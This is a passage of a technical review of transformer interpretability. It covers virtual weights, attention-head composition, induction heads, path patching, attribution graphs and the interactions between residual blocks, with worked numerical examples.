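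Depth can still be useful when deleting a layer does no harm. Gahtan's similarity-based measure of effective depth cannot show that depth is unused, since it is low for any running sum of diverse updates. When Csordás and colleagues compared 132 language models, deeper ones performed better even after accounting for width. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, suggest how extra layers can help without adding steps. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers makes a similar estimate and contributes an independent error of size $1/\ell$. The combined error is then about $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, and because the loss grows with the square of the error, the part of the loss due to limited depth is about $1/\ell$. Going from 80 layers to 79 would raise that part by only 1.3%, but going from 80 to 40 would double it.

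Liu and colleagues fitted published results from about 200 language-model training runs and found that this part of the loss fell as $\ell^{-1.2 \pm 0.3}$. In small test networks, layers that refined smoothly gave an exponent of about 3 once training had converged, while layers that averaged their errors gave about 1. Updates from neighboring layers in Pythia models were also only weakly correlated, which is further evidence against smooth refinement. The evidence is not conclusive, because smooth refinement also gave an exponent near 1 early in training, and other mechanisms might produce the same pattern.

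Averaging is also compatible with computation in steps. When Pythia 12B completed a sentence about the location of the Space Needle, Liu and colleagues found one group of layers that retrieved information about the landmark and a later group that extracted "Seattle". Within each group, several layers seemed to contribute to the same step. A path through one layer from each group would have length two, however many layers the groups contain.

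## Virtual weights and composition between attention heads

Deleting a layer cuts every path through it at once, so the result doesn't show which later components depended on its output. Elhage and colleagues looked for such connections in the weights, without running the model. They multiplied one component's output matrix by a later component's input matrix. The product shows how much of the earlier component's output the later one can read.

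### Virtual weights

Suppose an MLP layer has neuron activations $a$ and adds $W_Oa$ to the residual stream, where $x$ stands for everything else in the stream. A later layer multiplies the stream by its input matrix $W_I$:

$$W_I(x + W_Oa) = W_Ix + (W_IW_O)\,a$$

Elhage and colleagues call the entries of $W_IW_O$ virtual weights. Each one is the direct effect of one earlier neuron on the input of one later neuron. The formula does not depend on the distance between the layers, so virtual weights can be large whether the two layers are adjacent or 50 layers apart.

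As a small example, take a stream of three numbers and an early neuron that writes in the direction $(1, 2, 0)$. The virtual weight to a later neuron is the dot product of this direction with the one the later neuron reads:

| Direction the later neuron reads | Virtual weight |
|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)$ | $1 + 2 = 3$ |
| $(0, 0, 3)$ | $0$ |
| $(2, -1, 0)$ | $2 - 2 = 0$ |

The early neuron has a direct path to each of the three later neurons, but only the one that reads $(1, 1, 0)$ receives anything along that path. The neuron that reads $(2, -1, 0)$ uses the same two coordinates as the early neuron but receives nothing, because the direction it reads is at right angles to the direction the early neuron writes.

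A virtual weight of zero rules out only direct influence. A component in between could read $(1, 2, 0)$ and write $(0, 0, 1)$, which would create a longer path to the neuron that reads $(0, 0, 3)$. A large virtual weight can also have no effect if a component in between cancels the earlier component's output. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some MLP neurons do this because the neurons' input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions.

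### Where a head looks and what it moves

An attention head has four matrices, but they matter only in pairs. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j$$

so it depends only on the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. In the same way, the head's output depends on the value and output matrices only through $W_{OV} = W_OW_V$. Elhage and colleagues call these two parts the QK circuit, which determines where the head looks, and the OV circuit, which determines what it moves from there. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, both products are matrices of 768 by 768 numbers. Each can respond to only 64 independent directions, however, because the head's queries, keys and values have only 64 numbers.

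Composition occurs when a later head picks up what an earlier head wrote. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) sorts it by the matrix of the later head that does so. With the earlier head labeled 1 and the later one 2, the three kinds are:

| Kind | Matrix that picks up the earlier output | What changes in the later head | Product to examine |
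|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | Query | What it looks for | $W_{QK}^{2\top}W_{OV}^1$ |
| K-composition | Key | Which positions match | $W_{QK}^2W_{OV}^1$ |
| V-composition | Value | What it moves | $W_{OV}^2W_{OV}^1$ |

Of the three, only V-composition adds to path length.

### The composition score and its correction

To compare pairs of heads, Elhage and colleagues reduced each product to one number. For K-composition it is

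$$\frac{\|W_{QK}^2W_{OV}^1\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^2\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^1\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the separate norms removes the overall size of the weights, so the score measures how well the directions match. Random matrices overlap slightly by chance, with a score of about $1/\sqrt d$ for a stream of $d$ numbers, or 0.036 for $d = 768$. Elhage and colleagues subtract this baseline. Most pairs of heads in their two-layer attention-only model scored well below what random matrices would.

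The original figure showed only one kind of composition in this model: K-composition between a single first-layer head and some of the second-layer heads. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug. To save time, their code had moved the last matrix of a product to the front. This doesn't change a matrix's trace or its nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

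$AB$ is zero, but $BA$ equals $A$ and has norm 1. The faulty score was high for the one connection shown in the figure and hid others. In the corrected figure, that connection remains as important, but two second-layer heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The model therefore contains more composition than the original article reported.

### Induction heads

The second-layer heads in that figure are induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a model cuts the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and has just reached "D" for the second time. The heads produce "urs" as follows:

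1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back and adds information about "D" to the stream.
2. The induction head computes its key at "urs" from the stream, so the key now contains the information that "D" came before.
3. At the second "D", the induction head's query matches keys with that information, so the head attends to "urs".
4. The head's OV circuit copies "urs" and raises its logit.

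The weights show what this requires. If the previous-token head attends entirely to position $j-1$, it adds $W_{OV}^1x_{j-1}$ to the stream at position $j$. The induction head's score for position $j$ is then

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}^2\,x_j + x_i^\top\big(W_{QK}^2W_{OV}^1\big)x_{j-1}$$

The second term should be large when the current token $x_i$ is the same as $x_{j-1}$. The term behaves this way if the product in brackets is close to a positive multiple of the identity matrix. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one attention layer is not enough for this, because the first "urs" and the second "D" share no information until an earlier head moves some.

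Elhage and colleagues tested this account in two ways. First, they gave the model random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary word statistics were no help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. Second, they checked the eigenvalues of the matrices used to match and copy tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens increases the score of that same combination, and these heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices. This result did not follow from the high K-composition scores that had led them to notice the heads, since negative eigenvalues could equally produce a high score.

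In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained a small transformer with two attention layers and one head per layer to copy repeated segments. After about 2,000 steps, the first layer's OV matrix and the second layer's QK matrix abruptly aligned. At the same time, the model began to copy segments that were longer than any in its training data and drawn from a different mix of tokens. A one-layer model never learned the copying rule.

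Song and colleagues found similar matches in GPT-2 and in models of 7 to 11 billion parameters. Exchanging QK matrices among a model's induction heads only slightly lowered the probability of the correct token, whereas replacing them with QK matrices from randomly chosen other heads lowered it sharply. In another test on GPT-2, they edited the QK matrices of a quarter of all heads. Accuracy fell slightly when these heads could use only 50 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and heavily when they could use only the other 718. The previous-token heads thus seem to share a small set of directions with induction heads in several layers, so one previous-token head could supply information to many induction heads, however many layers separate them.

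Larger models depend on induction heads for some tasks. When Song and colleagues disabled 250 induction heads in Llama 2 70B, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59% to 1%. Disabling 250 random heads lowered it to 50%. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling induction heads reduced two smaller models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to chance performance on synthetic sequences. These tests disable whole heads, so they do not show what determines where the heads attend. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs.

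Previous-token heads and induction heads can be many layers apart. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) classified the 192 heads of a model with multi-head latent attention, a design that computes keys and values from one compressed vector. The previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5, and all five induction heads were in layer 12. If they work together, they do so across a gap of 7 to 11 layers, although the mechanism takes only two heads. However, the study classified the heads by their attention patterns, which do not show whether these particular heads are connected. The study also suggests that the compressed vector forces induction heads into a single layer, but five heads in one model are weak evidence for this.

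### Composition in larger models

The composition score works less well outside toy models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested it on GPT-2 small, using a task for which researchers already knew what many heads do. The model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, inhibition heads use this to steer attention away from "John", and mover heads copy the remaining name. Pairs of heads known to be connected did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

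A calculation suggests why, assuming that each head uses its 64 directions equally strongly. Two heads with exactly the same directions score 0.125, and two unrelated heads score about 0.036. Two heads that share one direction exactly but are otherwise unrelated score about 0.039, so a connection through a single direction barely raises the score.

Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For an inhibition head in layer 8, one part's Q-composition score with a mover head in layer 9 was five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's parts. Deleting the best-scoring part of an inhibition head typically weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%. The method also recovered V-composition between heads in layers 3 and 7, but it failed for K-composition between previous-token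 and induction heads. That connection may involve too many dimensions for the method to detect, since Song and colleagues used 50 to capture it.

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object that the composition score gives most weight to the few directions a head uses most strongly. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength and measures only how much two sets of directions overlap. For heads with 64 directions, it ranges from 0 to 64, and unrelated heads in GPT-2 small would score about 5.3.

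One test of the projection kernel and the composition score ranked pairs of heads by each measure and checked whether the top pairs contained heads with a known role in the task. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would give roughly 0.25, the projection kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The projection kernel also did better in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B. But the test counts heads whose role lies outside the task as errors, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the connections are false.

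The composition score often gave high values to pairs of heads in widely separated layers, such as 1 and 11. Yamagiwa and colleagues consider this a flaw because it obscures how information flows from layer to layer. That criticism is fair only if strong connections are mostly between nearby layers, and the weights alone are not enough to determine whether they are.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) combined weights with interventions to find a non-local connection. They studied why persuasive text makes Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 switch to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3, a head in layer 17 copies whichever option it attends to. Restoring only this head's attention pattern from a run without the persuasive text raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points, and restoring its whole output raised it by 47.

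This head's attention depends mainly on a single direction in the option tokens' vectors, which its key matrix reads. Heads in earlier layers respond to persuasive keywords and change the option tokens' vectors along that direction, an example of K-composition. Across the four models, changing the attention output of layers several steps before the copying heads generally had the strongest effect, while changing the layers immediately before them had much less, so the layer gap is a poor guide to influence in this case. The earlier heads' output directions also aligned better with the direction the key matrix reads, which is consistent with the intervention results.

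### Virtual attention heads

In V-composition, two heads act together as one. With attention frozen, the path through head 1 and then head 2 adds the following to the stream at position $i$:

$$\sum_j (A^2A^1)_{ij}\,W_{OV}^2W_{OV}^1\,x_j$$

The path through one attention head and then a second has the same form as a single head with attention pattern $A^2A^1$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^2W_{OV}^1$, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. If each gives the previous token a weight of 0.8, the virtual head gives the token two back a weight of at least $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do the latter. Combining a head that finds the previous clause with one that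 finds a subject could locate the subject of the previous clause.

Virtual heads can also consist of three or more heads, one from each of several layers. Each combination corresponds to one path, so the formula for counting paths also gives the number of combinations. For GPT-2 small, the numbers are:

| Heads combined | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary heads) | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
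| 3 | 380,160 |
| 4 | 10,264,320 |

For a fixed number of heads per layer, the number of pairs grows with roughly the square of depth and the number of triples with its cube. Elhage and colleagues argue that with so many combinations, virtual heads could handle many tasks too small to justify an ordinary head, such as checking whether a text is in the first or third person. In their two-layer model, however, the virtual heads contributed little to the predictions. GPT-2 small does use V-composition in the task about John and Mary, where duplicate-token heads feed the values of inhibition heads. The output of that virtual head then enters a mover head's query and affects where the mover head attends.

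### Possible connections and actual ones

A virtual weight describes what would happen if the earlier component were active. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Position also matters for attention heads, because an earlier head may write in exactly the direction that a later head's key reads, but at positions where the later head's attention remains close to zero.

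Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, measure connections on actual text. They run the model once and split each attention score into contributions from all earlier components. They count a component's connection to a head as strong if its contributions differ between positions, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, these connection strengths predicted how much removing a component's communication would harm the model, with rank correlations within layers between 0.72 and 0.96.

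The same method traces connections separately through queries, keys and values. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads appeared among the contributors to induction heads' keys in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3. On real sentences, this confirms the K-composition that Merullo and colleagues could not recover from the weights. But a large contribution doesn't prove that a component matters for the task, because first-layer components ranked high on every prompt, including prompts from which Chen, Plaat and van Stein had removed the task.

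Equal virtual weights can also have unequal effects because layer normalization divides by the stream's standard deviation, which differs from layer to layer. If a neuron in an early layer has a virtual weight of 3 to neurons in two later layers, and the stream's standard deviation is 10 at one and 50 at the other, the effects are 0.3 and 0.06. All contributions to the same later neuron at the same position share one divisor, so comparing them is safe. Comparisons between paths through different layers are less reliable, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Attention keys complicate matters further because the softmax compares positions, and each position has its own divisor.

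The composition score does not avoid any of this, because it ignores the size of the stream and divides out the size of the weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that the score changed substantially after a standard preprocessing step that simplifies the weights.

### Interference weights

Virtual weights can also be large by accident, because a model represents more features than the stream has dimensions. In a 50-layer transformer whose MLPs have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, the first 25 layers contain 100 neurons for every dimension. The features' directions must therefore overlap, which is called superposition. For example, three features in a two-dimensional stream can have directions at most 120 degrees apart. A neuron that reads one feature's direction then receives 1 from that feature and $-0.5$ from each of the others, although the model may have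 no use for these two connections.

Such accidental connections are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider them a central obstacle to describing a model's computation for all inputs. They say they studied attribution graphs, which explain the model's output on a single prompt, mainly to avoid interference.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) identified examples of virtual weights in a trained transformer. Their model had one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalization. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus a correction for the transcoder's error. Writing out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million weights.

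A large virtual weight can have little effect on the model's predictions. For example, to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the logits favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can therefore only make predictions worse, but it rarely matters because other paths lower the logit for "utions".

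Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it, and its helpfulness is how much the loss would rise. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, the effectiveness is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source, $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. A weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 is therefore much less effective than a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.1. The difference is a factor of about 56 if their sources are equally active. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token.

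Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Sometimes the largest weights were helpful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose top weights led to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Effectiveness indicated better than size whether a weight was helpful. The most effective weights were helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

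Filtering out interference still left a complex model. In a random sample of virtual weights, 48% were helpful on average, many only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of all virtual weights supply 90% of the total helpfulness. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

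## Isolating and tracing particular paths

Virtual weights show which paths could carry information. Researchers find out which paths a model uses by running it with some paths intact and others removed or altered. Two such experiments directly compared paths of different lengths.

### Removing paths above a chosen length

Elhage and colleagues saw little V-composition between individual heads in their two-layer attention-only model, but many weak virtual heads could still matter together. To check, they designed a procedure that removes all paths above a chosen length at once:

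1. Run the model on a text and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns frozen. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Only the direct path from the embedding to the logits remains.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. This restores the paths through one head.
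4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition restores paths that are one head longer.

Suppose the stream starts at 1, and two layers with frozen attention multiply their inputs by 0.5 and 0.2. The second run outputs 1 and saves the layers' outputs, 0.5 and 0.2. The third run adds these saved values to the stream and outputs 1.7. In that run, the second layer receives 1.5, so its saved output becomes 0.3. The fourth run outputs $1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8$, which matches the full model's output. Paths of length one therefore contribute 0.7 and the path of length two contributes 0.1, as in the path expansion. For 12 layers of 12 heads, the procedure takes 14 runs, although there are about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ paths.

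The drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much paths of each length contribute. In the two-layer model, paths through two heads contributed little. Among the paths through one head, those through second-layer heads contributed most.

This is good evidence about that model, but a two-layer model has no paths through more than two layers. The procedure also favors short paths. If a short path and a long path could each predict a token correctly without the other, the procedure credits the short one because it restores that path first.

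### Testing paths of one length alone

Dong and colleagues trained three small transformers normally and then tested paths of each length on their own. They picked a random set of paths of the same length, added up their outputs, normalized the sum, and used the result to make predictions.

| Task | Training data | Layers and heads per layer | Accuracy with paths of length one |
|---|---|---|---|
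| Memorize a random 0 or 1 for each token | 500 sentences | 6 and 2 | above 0.8 |
| Sort letters alphabetically | 1,000 sequences of 8 letters | 6 and 2 | above 0.6 |
| Find the points on the outer boundary (convex hull) of a set | 10,000 sets of 10 points | 6 and 3 | above 0.65 |

Accuracy fell as paths got longer, and long paths did little better than guessing. Paths of length zero were also useless, probably because they cannot combine information from different positions. On the convex-hull task, the difference between short and long paths was smaller, but results for long paths varied widely. Dong and colleagues conclude that transformers rely almost exclusively on short paths and underuse the capacity of long ones.

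However, a path can be useless alone and still matter in combination with others. Suppose a model has to choose between two labels, and a positive score means that it chooses correctly:

| Paths used | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | +3 | +3 | +3 | −1 | 75% |
| Long paths | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | 25% |
| All paths | +2 | +2 | +2 | +1 | 100% |

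The long paths alone do worse than guessing, but without them the model would get input 4 wrong. Elhage and colleagues' procedure would detect this contribution because it adds long paths to the short ones.

Sampling causes another problem. A model with six layers of two heads has 12 paths of length one and 240 of length four. Sampling 12 paths of each length would include every path of length one but only 5% of those of length four, and a small sample may do badly where the full sum would do well. Dong and colleagues tried several sample sizes, which reduces this concern. Normalizing the sum also discards its size, so the test measures how informative paths are but not how much they contribute to the model's output.

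### What frozen attention leaves out

Both experiments take their attention patterns from the intact model. In the test by Dong and colleagues, a path of length one through a head in layer 6 therefore uses an attention pattern that five earlier layers helped to compute. Those layers may have done much of the sorting by determining which positions the head attends to, so the result doesn't show that one layer of attention can sort letters.

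An induction head counts as a path of length one even though it relies on an earlier head through K-composition. The model studied by Elhage and colleagues relies on this K-composition, so two-step computation is important in it even though paths of length two add little. They say that their result rules out only V-composition as important, and that variants of the procedure could isolate Q- or K-composition.

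One variant would recompute the attention patterns in every run instead of freezing them. In the third run, each pattern would then depend only on the embeddings, so induction would not work until the fourth run, when induction heads could use the output of the previous-token head. This variant would measure how many heads in sequence a prediction needs, whether they affect one another through queries, keys or values.

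### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Path patching lets attention patterns change, so it can detect effects through queries and keys. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced it to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary with "Mary". On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56.

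To test whether one head directly affects a later one, Wang and colleagues first ran the model on the sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then reran the original sentence, replacing the earlier head's contribution to the later head's input with its output from the altered version. This change could reach the later head through skip connections and MLPs, but not through other heads. The model then computed everything after the later head as usual, and a large drop in the logit difference showed that the connection mattered.

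Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward. Three mover heads in layers 9 and 10, counting from zero, had the strongest positive effect on the logit difference. They then looked for heads that affect the mover heads' queries and found four inhibition heads, and continued in this way to the start of the circuit. It contains 26 heads of seven kinds. The longest chain has four heads:

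| Head | What it does | How the next step uses its output |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Records, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before | In the key |
| Induction head | Finds that token from the second "John" and signals that the name is repeated | In the value |
| Inhibition head | Brings this signal to the end of the sentence | In the query |
| Mover head | Avoids "John", attends to "Mary" and copies it | Directly in the logits |

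A shorter chain of three heads starts with a duplicate-token head, which does not depend on a previous-token head. With attention frozen, however, "Mary" reaches the logits through the mover head alone, a path of length one. The same computation therefore has length one if we count only the heads that carry the name, and four if we also count those that determine which name to carry.

Even the longer count leaves out MLPs, because path patching treats a route through an MLP as a direct connection between heads. GPT-2 small still did the task well when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP after the first, but it failed when they removed all of them. The chain may therefore pass through more than four blocks.

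The circuit may also be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues disabled the mover heads, backup heads that normally do not copy the name took over. Such compensation makes deletion results hard to interpret. The circuit did better than a simpler one on most tests but failed the most demanding ones.

### How much a set of paths explains

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. In the unraveled view, the paths that a hypothesis calls important receive the original text, and all others receive a different text. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. Its score is

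$$1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the unimportant paths receive other text}}{\text{average change when all the paths receive other text}}$$

so a perfect hypothesis scores 100%. A bad one can score below zero.

They applied this to induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. For this test, the denominator covers only the paths through the two induction heads. Giving all of those paths text from another document changed the loss on each token by 0.702 on average. The minimal account of induction says that the values and queries come directly from the token embeddings, while the keys depend on the previous-token head. It explained only 28% of the heads' effect:

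| Input to the induction heads | Minimal account | Revised account |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64% | 86% |
| Query | 49% | 73% |
| Key | 53% | 56% |
| All three | 28% | 49% |

For values and queries, the revised account adds paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position. These heads only transform the token's own vector, so the large improvement shows that a path can get longer without adding a step that moves information between tokens. For keys, the revised account uses only the preceding token but lets every first-layer head pass on information about it. The small improvement suggests that tokens further back also matter, perhaps because the heads match sequences longer than one token.

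The result for values seems to conflict with the finding of Elhage and colleagues that paths of length two add little. The two groups studied different models, and the conflict may be partly because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss on each token, whereas Elhage and colleagues compared overall losses. If removing some paths raises the loss by 0.1 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest, the overall loss stays the same while the average absolute change is 0.1.

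### Attribution graphs

Path patching tests hypotheses that researchers already have. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a way to graph a model's computation on one prompt without choosing the paths in advance. They applied it to an 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Like DifFRACT, the method uses transcoders, frozen attention and error corrections, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Each contribution is one edge of the graph and equals the source's activity times a virtual weight.

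In one example, the model completes the name of an invented organization, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". The word "Digital" activates features for that word, which activate features for putting its first letter in the right position. These activate a feature for producing "DAG", which raises the logit of that token. "Analytics" and "Group" contribute in the same way. Each group of features also has a direct edge to the logit, so the same word affects the answer along paths with one, two or three features.

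To measure path length, Ameisen and colleagues took the absolute value of every edge weight and rescaled the weights into each node to sum to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. For example, if the output receives half of its input directly from a token and half from a feature that depends only on that token, the average path length is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$ edges. This method hides any cancellation between paths, as do the gradient measurements of Veit and colleagues.

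The average path length was 3.7 with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders. Path length is measured in edges, so an average path passed through about 2.7 features in the first case and 1.3 in the second. A single edge can include routes through several attention heads, so these path lengths are not counts of blocks.

### Cross-layer transcoders and the choice of unit

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones, so it can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model an analogy that started with Zagreb and Croatia and continued with Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, features in layer 1 replaced them all.

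One feature describes the computation more clearly than seven if the layers only strengthen the same signal. But only the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another. If this also happens in the original model, the shorter path leaves out part of the model's computation.

The training method encourages short paths because it penalizes one feature that writes to several layers less than several features that each write to one. The penalty applies to a transcoder's active features, and for a cross-layer feature it depends on the length of all its output vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of 4.

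Suppose feature A activates feature B in the next layer of the original model, and B activates feature C. If C is active whenever A is, a cross-layer transcoder can produce C's output directly from A. The predictions stay the same, but the path through B disappears from the graph. Blocking B would then stop C in the original model but not in the replacement model.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this failure in a toy model that computes a logical function with a known circuit. Cross-layer transcoders replaced the model's multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones. The study also reports preliminary evidence from language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes led to very different explanations of the same behavior. A short average path length in a cross-layer graph is therefore weak evidence that the model computes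 in few steps.

Transcoder errors can also shorten the measured paths. An error term has no inputs in the graph, so no path from a token can pass through it. If errors supplied 20% of the input to every node, a one-edge path would keep 80% of its strength and a five-edge path would keep 33%. In one comparison, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the tokens with cross-layer transcoders and 37% with per-layer ones. Much of the influence they could not trace could belong to long paths.

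Freezing attention causes the same problem here as in the earlier experiments. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows direct edges from "Sally" to the prediction but not why the model attended to that name. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended doesn't show how the model picked the right option.

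Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features and measuring the response. The predicted influence between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they changed activity at one layer, the replacement model predicted the direction of the effect on the next layer fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew over later layers, so the graphs are least reliable for effects that span many layers.

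### Consistency and specificity of circuits

The path lengths in a circuit are informative about a task only if the circuit is stable and specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both conditions on six tasks, including addition, science questions and the Mary and John task, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, two automated methods scored all the components, and the top 10% formed that example's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its example circuits.

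When the components were heads and whole MLPs, a median of 89% of each example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit with one method, and 78% with the other. But these circuits were hardly specific to the task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit with the first method, and by 5.4 points more with the second. With single MLP neurons as components, removing a task's own circuit did much more damage than removing another task's, but only about 4% of each example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit.

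The method affected the circuits more than the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined heads and MLPs, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A chain in one of these circuits may therefore reflect the method as much as the model. The circuit of Wang and colleagues has stronger support because they tested its connections individually and checked what many of the heads do.

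### Interactions between residual blocks

Most of these methods give each path or component its own score, but the effect of one path can depend on another. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard et al., 2026) proves this for paths that enter the same component. Suppose a later component outputs the product of two inputs, both zero at first. Raising either input alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both makes it 1, so scoring the paths separately would miss both.

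Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, measured such interactions in two image networks, ResNet-18 with 8 blocks and ResNet-34 with 16. They ran every possible combination of active and inactive blocks, 256 for the smaller network and 65,536 for the larger. For two blocks, let $v$ with a subscript stand for the output when only the listed blocks are active, and $v_\emptyset$ for the output when none is. The interaction between the blocks is

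$$\Delta_{12} = v_{12} - v_1 - v_2 + v_\emptyset$$

The interaction between two blocks is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. For a larger group, the interaction is the joint effect minus the blocks' separate effects and the interactions of all smaller groups within it. The order of an interaction is the number of blocks in the group.

For the linear blocks $a$ and $b$, the interaction is $ab$, the same as the term for the path through both. With nonlinear blocks, the starting value, separate effects and interaction still sum exactly to the output, unlike the path functions. In the earlier example with $f_1(x) = -2x$, $f_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the input 1, the four outputs are $v_\emptyset = 1$, $v_1 = -1$, $v_2 = 2$ and $v_{12} = -1$. The separate effects are $-2$ and $1$, and the interaction is $-1 + 1 - 2 + 1 = -1$. Adding these to the starting value of 1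 gives the correct output of $-1$.

Yan and colleagues also show that adding or averaging the outputs of all the partial networks does not reproduce the full network's output. This mismatch is little evidence of nonlinearity, because it also occurs with linear blocks. A partial network contains every path through its active blocks, so the average for two linear blocks is $1 + a/2 + b/2 + ab/4$, while the full network gives $1 + a + b + ab$.

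The main result is that the total squared size of the interactions peaked at order 5 in the 8-block network and order 10 in the 16-block network. This seems to contradict the idea that residual networks work mainly through short paths. The totals peak at these orders partly because there are more medium-sized groups of blocks than small or large ones. If all interactions were equally large, the totals would peak at orders 4 and 8.

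Random variation would shift the peaks to even higher orders. An interaction of order $k$ combines $2^k$ outputs. If the outputs of the partial networks were unrelated random numbers, the total at order $k$ for $n$ blocks would be proportional to $\binom{n}{k}2^k$. These totals would peak at orders 5 and 6 for 8 blocks and at order 11 for 16, close to what Yan and colleagues found. The high orders may therefore largely reflect erratic outputs from networks with many blocks missing. Gradients instead measure the effect of small changes while every block is active, so both results can be correct.

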